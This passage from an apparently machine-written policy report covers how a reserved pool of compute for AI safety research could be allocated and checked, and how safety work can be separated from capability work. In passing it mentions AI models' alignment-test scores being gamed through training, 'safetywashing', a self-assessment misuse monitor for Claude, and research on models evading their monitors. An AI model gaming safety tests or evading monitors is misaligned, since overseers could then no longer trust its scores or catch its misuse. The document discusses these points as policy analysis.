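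| Programme | Size | Demand | Deadline to start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 63.5 million node-hours in 2025 | About 2.4 times supply on the two main machines | 6.5 months | Running every year |
| ALCC | 38 million node-hours in 2025 | Unclear | 5 months | Running every year |
| ACCESS Maximize | 4 million GPU-hours in one round, plus ordinary processors | Average project got 90% of its request | 2 months | Uncertain after April 2027 |
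| NAIRR | No single total | 50 good proposals for 35 places in the first round | About 2 months at first, now a monthly cycle | Becoming permanent |
| UK AI Research Resource | 8 million GPU-hours in the 2026 call | Unclear | Under 6 weeks | Expanding |
| EU AI Factories | 19 sites | Unclear | Depends on the size of the request | Expanding |
| CalCompute | None yet | None yet | None yet | Planned |

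### How much went to safety?

Of the general programmes, NAIRR came closest to favouring safety. In its first call, which had a deadline of March 1, 2024, it gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and said it would consider other fields second, according to NSF. In May it announced 35 winning projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that they included work on language-model safety, but also a model for aquatic science and a project on identifying agricultural pests.

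Of the 50 proposals that reviewers had approved, 15 missed out, while at least two projects with no obvious link to safety got in. The priority may still have worked, because the 15 may also have been unrelated to safety or may have needed machines that were already full. There is no public count of the hours that went to safety, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the priority made.

Priorities can also change from one call to the next. By 2025, NAIRR's priorities included cancer treatment, agriculture, manufacturing and climate, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. Britain's 2026 call favoured fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Safety wasn't a priority of its own, though a safety group could perhaps have applied under the last theme, which covers new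 algorithms and software tools. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund could get up to a million hours each on the same machine, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

The clearest public offer of compute for safety is Britain's Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, charities and companies. The fund is worth more than £27 million, and its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In 2025 it made grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also apply for cloud computing, and Amazon promised up to £5 million in credits for this.

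At $2 a GPU-hour, £5 million would buy a little over 3 million GPU-hours, or fewer at a large cloud company's list prices. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply that many GPU-hours in about two hours. Still, it is three times what Voltage Park gave to all of NAIRR, and it goes to a single field. The Alignment Project also pairs the credits with cash, so groups can hire people to run the experiments. It's too early to judge the research, and the published grant amounts don't show how many credits groups have used.

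None of these programmes seems to have reserved a fixed share of a public supercomputer for safety research. NAIRR gave safety research a preference, which was easy to drop when the government's interests changed. The Alignment Project offers credits donated by a company, which last only as long as the company keeps giving them. A fixed share written into law, like the 4 percent required of satellite broadcasters, would be harder to take away.

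### Do the programmes work well?

Officials know much more about how busy their machines are than about what the computing achieves. DiRAC treats 85 to 90 percent utilisation as an economic necessity, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. But one director told them that the amount of science a project produces is "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used".

They also simulated scheduling 500 jobs, each with a deadline and an assumed scientific value, and found that a busier computer can serve its users worse. A scheduler that knew everything in advance finished all 500 on time. Ordinary queueing rules finished about 340 and kept only about two thirds of the value, even though they kept the machine busier (82 percent against 61) and roughly halved the average wait. The values were invented, so the exact loss means little. But a safety test that finishes a week after a model's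 release is far less useful than one that finishes the day before, and neither utilisation nor average waiting time measures that difference.

Estimates of the economic return on supercomputers are high. One evaluation put the benefits of a British supercomputing programme at between 6.5 and 19.5 times its cost. Zachariadis and colleagues warn that such studies are scarce and use inconsistent methods. The studies also measure the value of having supercomputers at all, whereas someone designing a safety pool needs to know whether one way of choosing projects works better than another.

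A better test would compare INCITE's lowest-ranked winners with the best proposals it rejected. The two groups should be about equally good, so any difference in what they published later would mostly reflect the computing time. Britain's lottery could give even more reliable evidence, because it allocates computing time at random among some similarly rated projects.

There is even less evidence about the reviewers. INCITE sends applicants the written reviews but not the ratings or rankings, so outsiders can't check how often reviewers agreed. This matters because 92 percent of proposals are good enough but only 55 percent win, so most outcomes depend on which good proposals the reviewers think are best. Reviewers may disagree about that even when they agree about which proposals are bad.

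Established groups probably have an advantage. INCITE approved all 36 renewals for 2025 but only 45 of 110 new proposals, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because renewals continue projects that were already approved once. Stronger evidence is that applicants need test results from a large machine, which are easier to get for people who already use one. Britain's 2026 call also scored applicants on their previous use of AI chips. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that newcomers face the steepest barriers, but they rely on interviews and a survey of ten people, most of whom run or fund computing services.

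INCITE tries to correct for this by committing 10 percent of its time to researchers within ten years of their doctorate. They won 14 of the 75 awards for 2026. Bykov's summary of the 2025 awards reports that 48 percent of winners came from universities and 37 percent from government. It doesn't break down applicants by sector, so it can't show whether any group had a better chance. Safety research is a young field, and many of its researchers work at small nonprofits. A pool that rewarded a long record of supercomputer use would tend to miss them.

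### Small next to the companies

Isambard-AI's chips are roughly equal to H100s, and the machine can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply that many in 28 hours. All of INCITE's 2025 awards on Frontier came to about 153 million chip-hours, which is close to what 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet could supply in a year. Frontier's chips are also older and much slower than H100s. A 25 percent minimum for safety research at OpenAI would have reserved the equivalent of 78 Isambard-AIs.

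A pool twenty times the size of Isambard-AI would equal only about 6 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. So a public pool can't replace a minimum for safety compute inside the companies if the aim is to move a large share of frontier compute to safety research.

Public supercomputer time can still support a lot of useful research. Anthropic's agents used about 800 GPU-hours to test 1,601 training methods, and Britain's smallest route offers 10,000. The largest award in the 2026 call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would keep 320 chips running for six months. That is plenty for interpretability work on open models, or for testing detection methods on many deliberately deceptive ones, but not for training a frontier model from scratch. Even Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about three times as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

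Research that uses AI agents also needs access to commercial models, which run on a company's chips. Paying for the agents can be most of the cost of an experiment with small models. To support this research, public programmes would have to offer credits for commercial models alongside their own computing hours, as the Alignment Project does.

Isambard-AI is easily large enough for government tests of unreleased models, and Britain could free the chips at short notice by using its right to pause other users. Security is the harder problem. INCITE's centres protect their systems to a level rated moderate under US government standards, and they warn that they can't rule out risks to users' data. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a guarded facility for such tests, which would be much more secure.

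## How could a reserved pool be divided among safety projects?

A reserved pool for safety research could choose projects by expert review, as most public supercomputing programmes do, or it could draw lots, sell its hours for cash, or give each group an artificial currency to bid with. It could also keep some places for a favoured class, such as groups outside the AI companies. For a pool of a given size, the methods compare as follows:

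| Method | Procedure | What misreporting can gain | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A panel scores proposals and funds them from the top down | More hours, by overstating needs and promising too much | Established groups |
| Lottery above a bar | Reviewers reject weak proposals and a draw picks among the rest | More chances, by splitting one project into several entries | Newcomers, and sound but unremarkable projects |
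| Cash auction | The highest bidders win | A lower price, by underbidding where winners pay their own bids | Groups with money |
| Artificial currency | Groups bid with credits they can spend only in the pool | A bigger budget, by exaggerating plans when the pool hands out credits | Groups that can wait for a cheap week |
| Priority with reserved places | The pool ranks applicants but keeps some blocks for one class | A reserved place, by posing as a member of the class | The class, though how much depends on which blocks the pool fills first |

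### Reviewers and lotteries

Expert review takes a lot of work, and its results depend heavily on who does it. British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that their allocation reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours. An Australian study of 2,705 grant applications, cited in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), estimated that 59 percent of the winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and that only 9 percent of all applications would have won every time.

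Average scores still carry some information. Wang compared ways of choosing papers for extra places from 10,625 that a large machine-learning conference had rejected, judging each method by how often the chosen papers were later cited. When the extra places equalled a tenth of the papers accepted, choosing by highest average score beat a random draw by 6.6 percentile points. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did was about as good as a random draw. That counts against "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer approve a proposal against the wishes of the rest of the panel. But a conference paper is finished work, unlike a proposal, and average citations may miss the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find.

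Several funders now combine review with a lottery. Usually, reviewers reject proposals below a minimum score and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that a clearly better proposal can then lose to a weaker one. If the minimum is 5 out of 10, a proposal that reviewers place between 8 and 9 has the same chance of winning as one they place between 5 and 6.

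The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by estimating a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range lies below, and draws lots only among proposals whose range includes the line. That seems the better model for a compute pool, because it uses chance only when reviewers can't tell proposals apart.

A lottery may also change who applies. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage then rose from 13 to 19 percent of applicants and from 11 to 17 percent of winners. The ratio of their share of awards to their share of applications rose only from 85 to 89 percent, so most of their gain in awards came from the change in who applied. A lottery for a safety pool might similarly attract small nonprofits that expect a panel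 to reject them.

### The food banks' market

Feeding America, a US nonprofit, runs the best-known market in artificial currency, which it uses to distribute donated food to 210 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the system, which Prendergast helped to design.

Until 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload of food to the food bank at the front of a queue, which had four to six hours to accept. A food bank lost its place whether it accepted or refused, so it had little reason to turn down food it didn't need. Feeding America could end up offering potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when the food bank's warehouse was already full of them.

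Food banks now bid for truckloads of food with a currency called shares, which they can't exchange for money. Feeding America issues the shares according to need, measured roughly by the number of poor people in each area. Every weekday it posts about 50 truckloads and takes sealed bids, with deadlines at noon for some loads and 4 pm for the rest. The highest bidder for each load wins it and gives up the shares it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day to all the food banks, again according to need. If food banks spent 10,000 shares that day, one with 2 percent of the total need gets 200. Food banks can save any shares they don't spend.

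Some of the rules protect small food banks. They can borrow shares without interest and repay them out of later income, and two or more can bid jointly and split a truckload. Any food bank can sell food it doesn't want for shares. It can also bid a negative amount, which means it earns shares for taking a load that nobody wants.

The bids revealed needs that Feeding America hadn't known about. A pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks that mostly bought cheap food got 66 percent more of it than under the queue, and 10 percent more of the expensive food, partly because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent. About 11 percent of winning bids used borrowed shares. A committee set up to hear complaints of unfairness never received one.

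Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates that the market was worth as much to the food banks as 32.7 percent more food. About 48 percent of that gain came from offering many loads at once, so that food banks could compare them, and 36 percent came from letting them show how badly they wanted each load. These figures come from a model, because Altmann couldn't see what the food banks had in stock. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reported that the auctions were still running twice a day, 20 years after they began.

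A compute pool could copy most of this. It would post a batch of blocks, such as 50,000 GPU-hours on linked chips in the second week of March, and safety groups would bid credits for them. Older chips would go for few credits. A group could save up for a big experiment, or sell hours it couldn't use instead of spending them on a pointless run before they expired.

Setting budgets would be harder for compute than for food. Feeding America can count poor people, but there is no similar measure of how much compute a safety group deserves. A panel would still have to judge the groups, perhaps once a year, and the groups would exaggerate their plans to impress it. But the panel would only have to set one budget for each group, and the groups could then choose the chips and dates that suited them.

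Prendergast says the market worked mainly because food arrives constantly, so a food bank that loses today soon gets another chance, and because food banks expect to go on bidding for years. GPU-hours arrive constantly too, but many safety researchers have only one project. A student with a single experiment has no use for leftover credits, so will bid all of them at once, however little the experiment is worth. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) analyses a form of currency that nobody can save. Bids in such a system can show which items a buyer prefers, but not whether one buyer needs compute more than another this month.

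### Google's credits for chips

Google already uses artificial currency to divide AI training chips among its own teams. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes this market, which covers several hundred thousand chips and is much faster than the auctions Google tried in 2009. Managers give each team an income of credits. An automatic bidder works down the team's list of jobs, and about once a minute the system finds the price at which demand for each type of chip equals supply. If the price rises too far, a team can lose the chips its jobs are running on.

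Credits work better than a fixed ration of chips when needs change from week to week. Suppose two teams share two blocks a week for two weeks. Each block is worth $10,000 to team A in the first week and $1,000 in the second, and the reverse for team B. With a fixed ration of one block a week, each team gains $11,000. With credits, A can take both blocks in the first week and B both in the second, and each gains $20,000.

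In Google's market, 93 percent of chips were in use, compared with 75 percent in a pool of similar size that managers divided by hand. About 87 percent of the market's chips were running jobs prioritised through the market. In the other pool, only about 42 percent were running work that managers had prioritised, and many of the rest had gone to whatever job was waiting. The two pools may have run different kinds of work, though.

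Teams in Google's system pay only for jobs that run, so a team could push up the price for everyone else, without paying anything itself, by submitting a huge job that almost certainly can't start. Google relies partly on staff rules to prevent this. A safety pool shared by rival companies and nonprofits would have no common employer to enforce such rules, so it should probably charge for the chips it assigns, whether or not the job runs.

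### Chips, dates and model access together

Google's market sets prices only for AI chips and supplies memory and storage in proportion, because bids for combinations would make the market harder to use. But a safety project may need a certain type of chip in a certain month and access to a certain model, and have no use for one without the others. A food-bank-style market could sell ready-made packages, such as a place to test an unreleased model together with chips for the same week. This works as long as the managers can guess which packages people want.

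Business schools face the harder version, because each student wants a different combination of courses. Letting students pick their full schedules one at a time is simple, but the first can take every popular course before the second chooses anything. Budish (2010), in *The combinatorial assignment problem*, reports that people mostly reject this as unfair. Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, proposes a mechanism called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Each student gets almost the same budget of artificial money and reports which bundles of courses they prefer. A computer then looks for prices that nearly balance supply and demand when each student gets the best bundle they can afford.

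Suppose a pool has two blocks of chips in March, two in April, and one place to test an unreleased model in March. Groups A and B both want the test place with a March block, and B's second choice is one block in each month. Group C wants one April block. Their budgets are 102, 100 and 98 credits. The computer sets the price of the test place at 71 and of every block at 30:

| Group | Budget | Gets | Cost |
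|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | Test place and March block | 101 |
| B | 100 | March block and April block | 60 |
| C | 98 | April block | 30 |

Every item is allocated, and nobody is left with chips but no model. The budgets have to differ slightly, because if A and B each had exactly 100 credits, any price that let one of them buy the test place would let the other buy it too. B may envy A, but only for the test place, since B also has a March block. Budish's mechanism limits envy so that it would disappear if the luckier person gave up a single item.

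Supply and demand may not balance exactly. The largest possible mismatch is

√(σ × M) / 2

where M is the number of different items, σ is the smaller of M and 2k, and k is the most items that anyone can get. (The mismatch is the square root of the sum of the squared shortages and surpluses.) With 20 kinds of item and at most five per group, it is about 7 units. That hardly matters if the pool has 100 blocks of each kind. It matters a great deal for model access, where there may be only two or three places.

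The company Cognomos uses the method commercially to assign courses at professional schools, according to *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023). A compute pool would raise extra problems. Honest reporting is the best strategy in a large market, where no single person can move the prices, but a group that wanted a third of the chips might lower prices by hiding some of its demand. Repeating the basic method every month would also let the mismatches build up. *Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment* explains this problem and proposes a version for repeated use.

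Chance can also decide who gets a place. A got the only test place because its budget was two credits larger, and the pool would probably set such differences at random. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) criticises the mechanism as neither efficient nor free of envy when judged by people's chances before the draw.

### Which places to fill first

Suppose a pool has ten equal blocks and reserves four of them for groups outside the AI companies. Twelve applicants want one block each. Reviewers rank them by score from best to worst, where I is a team inside a company and O is an outside group:

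I O I I O I I O I O O O

If the reserved blocks are filled first, they go to the four best outsiders, who rank 2nd, 5th, 8th and 10th. The six insiders take the six open blocks, because they all rank above the two remaining outsiders. Outsiders get four blocks in total, the same number they would have got without any reservation, since four of the top ten applicants are outsiders.

If the pool fills the open blocks first, they go to the top six applicants, two of whom are outsiders. The four reserved blocks then go to the outsiders ranked 8th, 10th, 11th and 12th. Outsiders now get six blocks, and the insiders ranked 7th and 9th get nothing.

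Boston made this mistake with its schools. From 1999 the city reserved half the places at each school for children who lived within walking distance, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of free choice. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) found that the policy had almost no effect because the city filled the reserved places first. In the youngest grade studied, 47.2 percent of applicants got into a school near home. The figure would have been 46.2 percent with no reservation, and 54.8 percent if the city had filled the open places first. Boston's 50 percent reservation did about as much as a 5 to 10 percent reservation would have done if filled last. Once people understood this, the city dropped the reservation.

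The order makes no difference if the favoured group is too weak to win any open places. If all six outsiders had ranked below all six insiders, the outsiders would have got four blocks either way. A reservation filled first is a guaranteed minimum, while one filled last adds to what the group wins on merit. Both can be reasonable, but a rule reserving "four blocks for outsiders" is ambiguous unless it specifies the order. Voters may not notice the difference. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (*Reversing Reserves*, 2020) surveyed 1,013 people and found widespread misunderstanding of such systems, which can lead people to support policies that do little for them.

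A safety floor inside a company is ambiguous in the same way, because the company's existing safety work may or may not count towards it.

### Tests that can't wait

Testers who get only a few days with a model before its release can't wait for a funding round and might lose a daily auction, so they need chips available on demand.

Keeping the testers' chips idle between tests would waste most of their capacity. If testers need 50,000 GPU-hours within five days of getting a model, they need about 417 chips. Doing this six times a year would use only 8 percent of the chips' annual capacity. Between tests, the pool could lend the chips to other safety projects, on the condition that testers can take them back at once. Borrowers would need to save their progress regularly.

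Google does this with chips it keeps for sudden surges in customer traffic. These chips were once underused, but Google now lends them to training jobs through the market and can reclaim them within minutes. Together with chips that arrived before their intended users could take them, they increased the market's capacity by at least 25 percent throughout a ten-week period.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as urgent. Zachariadis and colleagues warn that people will exaggerate if priority depends on their own word. The pool could tie priority to the developer's notice of a release date, which testers can't invent. Or it could give each testing group a few priority claims a year, and fewer the next year if the group claims many more hours than it uses. In a credit market, the pool could issue extra credits to testers on the day a developer gave notice. Prices would rise a little for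 everyone, and nobody would have to decide which project should lose its chips.

If the model stays on the developer's own cluster, priority has to apply there.

### A few large awards or many small ones

In Gan's model of an AI company, the part of safety learning that depends on compute grows with the square root of the compute used. If the same were true of separate research groups, dividing a million GPU-hours equally among 20 equally good groups would produce about 4.5 times as much of this learning as giving it all to one. But some experiments need a minimum amount of compute. If testing a method on a model near the frontier takes 400,000 GPU-hours, a group with an award of 50,000 couldn't run the test.

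The 20 groups also won't be equally good, though going further down the ranking may worsen results only slightly. Wang describes a US health institute that briefly had extra money and funded 165 projects that ranked too low for its usual funding. Per dollar, they had about the same citation impact as 458 projects that had ranked high enough. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, which may have helped them.

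Large awards can also become self-perpetuating. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that when AI agents do much of the work, two equally able researchers with unequal compute will produce unequal results, and people will attribute the difference to ability. Judging applicants by past output would then keep favouring whoever got the most compute in the first round. Using results per GPU-hour instead would overcorrect, because small projects usually look best on that measure.

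A sensible compromise is to start with many small awards and offer large ones to the groups whose early results justify them. This takes longer, but a failed idea uses 50,000 GPU-hours instead of 400,000.

### Matching the method to the work

A quick eligibility check is enough for small experiments on open models while the pool has spare computing hours. When demand exceeds supply, a lottery among sound proposals is easy to run and fair to newcomers.

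Credits suit established safety teams that run experiments all year and can wait for a week when computing time takes fewer credits. These include interpretability groups and teams that run automated research agents, since much of their work can be paused and resumed. Budish's method is worth the extra complexity only if dozens of groups want different combinations of chips and dates. It is a poor way to assign two or three places to test an unreleased model, which a panel can do directly.

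Very large experiments need expert review, because there will be few applicants and each mistake would waste a lot of computing power. The Swiss rule could decide between applications that the panel can't separate. Testing before a model's release needs standing priority, with the testers approved well in advance.

Cash auctions suit safety research least, since many of the groups doing it have little money. The pool's managers can favour outside groups under any of these methods by reserving places for them, but they should publish the order in which they fill those places.

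## How can safety research be told from capability research?

However a pool chooses its projects, somebody has to decide which ones count as safety research. The decision matters even more for a safety floor inside a company, because relabelling a small part of its capability research could greatly increase the share counted as safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, and research with little effect on capability takes 4 percent. Relabelling one sixteenth of the capability research would raise that 4 percent to 8.

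Safety research could be identified by what the researchers intend, though intentions are hard to check and work started for the sake of safety can still speed up AI. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety tests, uses results instead, defining safety research as a set of clear research goals that are "empirically separable" from general advances in capability. This definition excludes a lot of work that makes models safer, since AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. The Institute for Progress draws a wider boundary that includes helping society withstand attacks. That could cover a model that finds flaws in hospital software so that engineers can repair them, though such a model would also be good at hacking.

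### Three projects near the line

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, to teach models goals that nobody could write down exactly. It then helped turn language models that only continued a text into ChatGPT. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments have a similar double use, because a method that gets good mathematics out of a model trained on faulty answers could also save a company the cost of correcting its training data.

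*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second project, a safeguard at Anthropic. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The check needs little extra computing power because the model has already processed the conversation.

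The assessments also improve as the model does. A company could therefore train a stronger model and truthfully report better misuse detection, even though that model would also be more useful to attackers.

The work of Chen and colleagues' agents looks like a clearer case of safety research, but compute used to make the agents better at it would probably make them better at capability research too. They had to reduce ten faults, including deception, while largely preserving the model's general capability, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent that can propose a training method, try it out and keep whatever scores best could do the same with a coding test. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, calls such jobs "number-go-up tasks" and notes that AI companies are automating more and more of them to speed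 up capability research.

### What a better safety score shows

A company can most easily defend a project as safety research by showing a better score on a safety test, but such scores can mislead. *Safetywashing* compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities, and found that many of the safety scores closely tracked both capability and training compute. If a test of truthfulness asks factual questions, for example, a bigger model scores higher because it knows more facts, even if nobody has made it more honest. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

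A correlation across models shows a weakness in the test, but not whether a particular project is safety research. A method might raise a score that usually tracks capability without making the model more capable. A better check is to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method. Chen and colleagues did this and found that safety can improve while capability stays about the same, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

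A regulator will probably find it easier to judge whether a project advances capability than whether it makes models safer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in how the tests relate to real-world risk. Companies also publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

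Either judgment depends on information the company controls. In 2026 the testing organisation METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, reports that each question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, but it would still need to know what to ask for.

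### Counting doubtful work as capability

In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield proposed a definition of "capabilities activities" that exempts narrow safety work and narrow product development. The definition also favours access for outside users, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability research that slows AI progress when a government restricts the work it covers, and that companies can't escape by reframing their projects. Experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability. Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything a company does as capability research would meet all these requirements but leave no exemption for safety research.

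They would much rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. A small experiment can produce a valuable idea, as Chen's agents showed, but a company normally has to try an idea on large models before relying on it, and those trials would use too much computing to be treated as negligible.

Dean and Larsen draw a similar line. Their definition of capability research includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running AI inside the company for any of these purposes. They admit there are many edge cases, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for work that greatly advances capability.

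Under rules like these, both training from human feedback and weak-to-strong experiments that make a model better at coding would count as capability research. Running self-assessment on customers' conversations would fall under monitoring, which Dean and Larsen list separately from research, but training a stronger model to do the assessing would count as capability research. Training a model not to deceive people while holding its general capability steady would probably count as narrow safety work, but building better research agents probably wouldn't.

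This approach could discourage some of the best safety research. A company with two ways to make a model less deceptive would have a reason to choose the one that didn't also make the model more useful, even if the other worked better. Dean and Larsen warn that staff may also misclassify their work without meaning to deceive anyone. When a label decides whether a team gets chips, its members learn to describe their projects in whatever terms get them the most chips.

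Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if such work proves too hard to judge. This could work for a cap but not for a safety floor, because no project would then count towards the floor. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs a verified record of what compute was used for, but the record for a cap could be simpler than one for a floor.

### Making companies publish

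The AI Futures Project proposed its publication rule because it thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research. Under the rule, a company could still use the reserved compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and would earn the company $3 million if nobody else had the results. If competitors got the results on the same day, the company might earn only $500,000, so the experiment would no longer be worth running.

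By default, the company would publish all results and code, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and would be instructed to make sure that any progress on capability was published. Competitors could help catch cheating because, as Cotra notes, they have the most relevant expertise and the strongest incentives to report it.

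A requirement to publish works less well when competitors can't use the results. A fix to one company's training software may be worth a lot to that company and nothing to anyone else, so having to publish it is no deterrent. A company could also build on a discovery for months before publishing it, unless the rule set a short deadline.

The main drawback of requiring publication is that the research may become less relevant to the most advanced models. A company won't want to use its production code and newest algorithms in experiments it has to publish, so it will tend to study older or openly available models. Chen's experiments on small models would fit the rule easily, but Anthropic might have needed permission to withhold much of the detail of the related trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That trial was also more relevant to whether the methods work on a frontier model,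 which is the question people most want answered. Auditors could allow more secrecy, but they would then have to judge whether the secret part was really safety research, which the publication requirement was meant to avoid.

Publication also makes accidental spillovers larger, because every company gets them. If someone published a better way to train models from human feedback, all the frontier companies could soon have more useful products. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) disputes the claim that capability researchers have already thought of anything a safety researcher is likely to publish, because complex questions leave many lines of thought for outsiders to find. Chinese companies could also read the published work. AI Futures Project is wary of making American companies publish all their research without an international agreement,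 so it limits the domestic rule to safety research.

### Charging for the capability gain

AI Futures Project considers a third option competitive with publication. The company could keep its safety research private, but auditors would check that the compute went to safety. They would also estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models, and the floor would go up or down accordingly.

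If *r* is the amount of capability progress from an hour of safety research, compared with an hour of ordinary capability research, then

effective capability share = capability share + *r* × safety share

With 5 percent of compute in capability research and 25 percent in safety, an *r* of 0.2 gives an effective share of 10 percent, which matches the Project's assumption. If *r* were 0.4, the effective share would be 15 percent, 50 percent more than the regulator had planned.

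The regulator could respond by halving the safety floor to 12.5 percent, which would bring the effective share back to 10 percent. But this would reward the company for mixing capability work into its safety research by requiring less safety research. Deducting the extra gain from the company's capability allowance would be better. With an *r* of 0.4, the company would still have to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, but it would lose the 5 percent it had for capability research. This would give it a reason to choose safety projects with smaller spillovers, but also to hide spillovers from the auditors.

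Charging handles mixed projects better than a yes-or-no classification. A company could keep improving its training from human feedback, with each hour of computing counted partly as capability research. Self-assessment would add almost nothing to its charge, but training a stronger model to do the assessing would be charged in full.

The estimates would be very uncertain, though, because the value of a discovery depends little on how much compute went into finding it. If a method found in 10,000 GPU-hours cut the compute needed for a 50-million-hour training run by 2 percent, it would save a million GPU-hours every time the company did such a run.

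Current measures of capability would also miss a lot. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the company trains it to be a useful assistant. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Training from human feedback and the methods that Chen's agents devised both come after pretraining, so an auditor using loss alone would count no capability gain from either.

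A score for the finished model would include those effects, but it may be too coarse to detect one project's contribution. When Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong idea on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Thirty such projects could together make a model noticeably stronger, even if each one's effect was too small to detect. Auditors would probably do better to set a standard rate for each type of research, and revise it as evidence came in, than to measure every project.

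### Tests of dangerous abilities

Evaluations are hard to classify as either safety or capability research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) treats risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, as separate from progress in developing AI safely. A test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result. It can also help make models more capable, because a company can train on a test of whether AI can do AI research. In 2023 some people in the field suspected that published tests of GPT-4 had inspired AutoGPT, an early AI agent.

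Compute used to test a model could count as evaluation if the scores went only to the people overseeing the model, and as capability research if they fed into training. Under a charging rule, most tests would incur only a small charge, because they leave the model unchanged. Tests in which evaluators find prompts or tools that improve a model's performance would incur a larger one, though evaluators often need to do this to learn how dangerous the model could be.

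Requiring publication causes more trouble, because once a test's questions are public, companies can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores unreliable. AI Futures Project itself suggests measuring capability with private tests, which are harder for companies to game. A publication rule would need a similar exception for safety tests.

Some results would be dangerous to publish. A study of how models evade their monitors could help an attacker, and even a safeguard can be easier to get around once people know its details. Zhang and colleagues give only an illustration of the instruction that Claude receives. Classification and charging both allow such work to stay private, as long as auditors can see it. Under the publication rule, however, auditors are supposed to make any progress on capability public. That would include an evaluator's discovery of a way to double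 a model's success at breaking into computers.

Under a sensible exception, the company would send dangerous results to government testers and competitors' safety teams. It would still lose much of the advantage of keeping a discovery to itself, so it would have little more reason than before to do capability research on the reserved compute. But each extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

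AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a minimum share for safety research of roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out the details of publication. The pilot could also test classification by having several experts independently sort the same 100 projects into safety and capability research, without knowing how the company had labeled them. If the experts disagreed about only five small projects, a regulator could count those as capability research with little effect on the total. If they disagreed about 40, including most of the largest, companies could very easily game a minimum based on the experts' labels.

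## How can the use of reserved compute be checked?

Once a regulator has defined safety research, it still has to find out how a company used its chips. The most detailed plan for this is the verified compute allocation disclosure, which AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026. A company would regularly report how it had divided its compute, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland says the auditor must confirm both that the company used the compute on its books as it claims and that it has no compute off the books.

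### From job log to published shares

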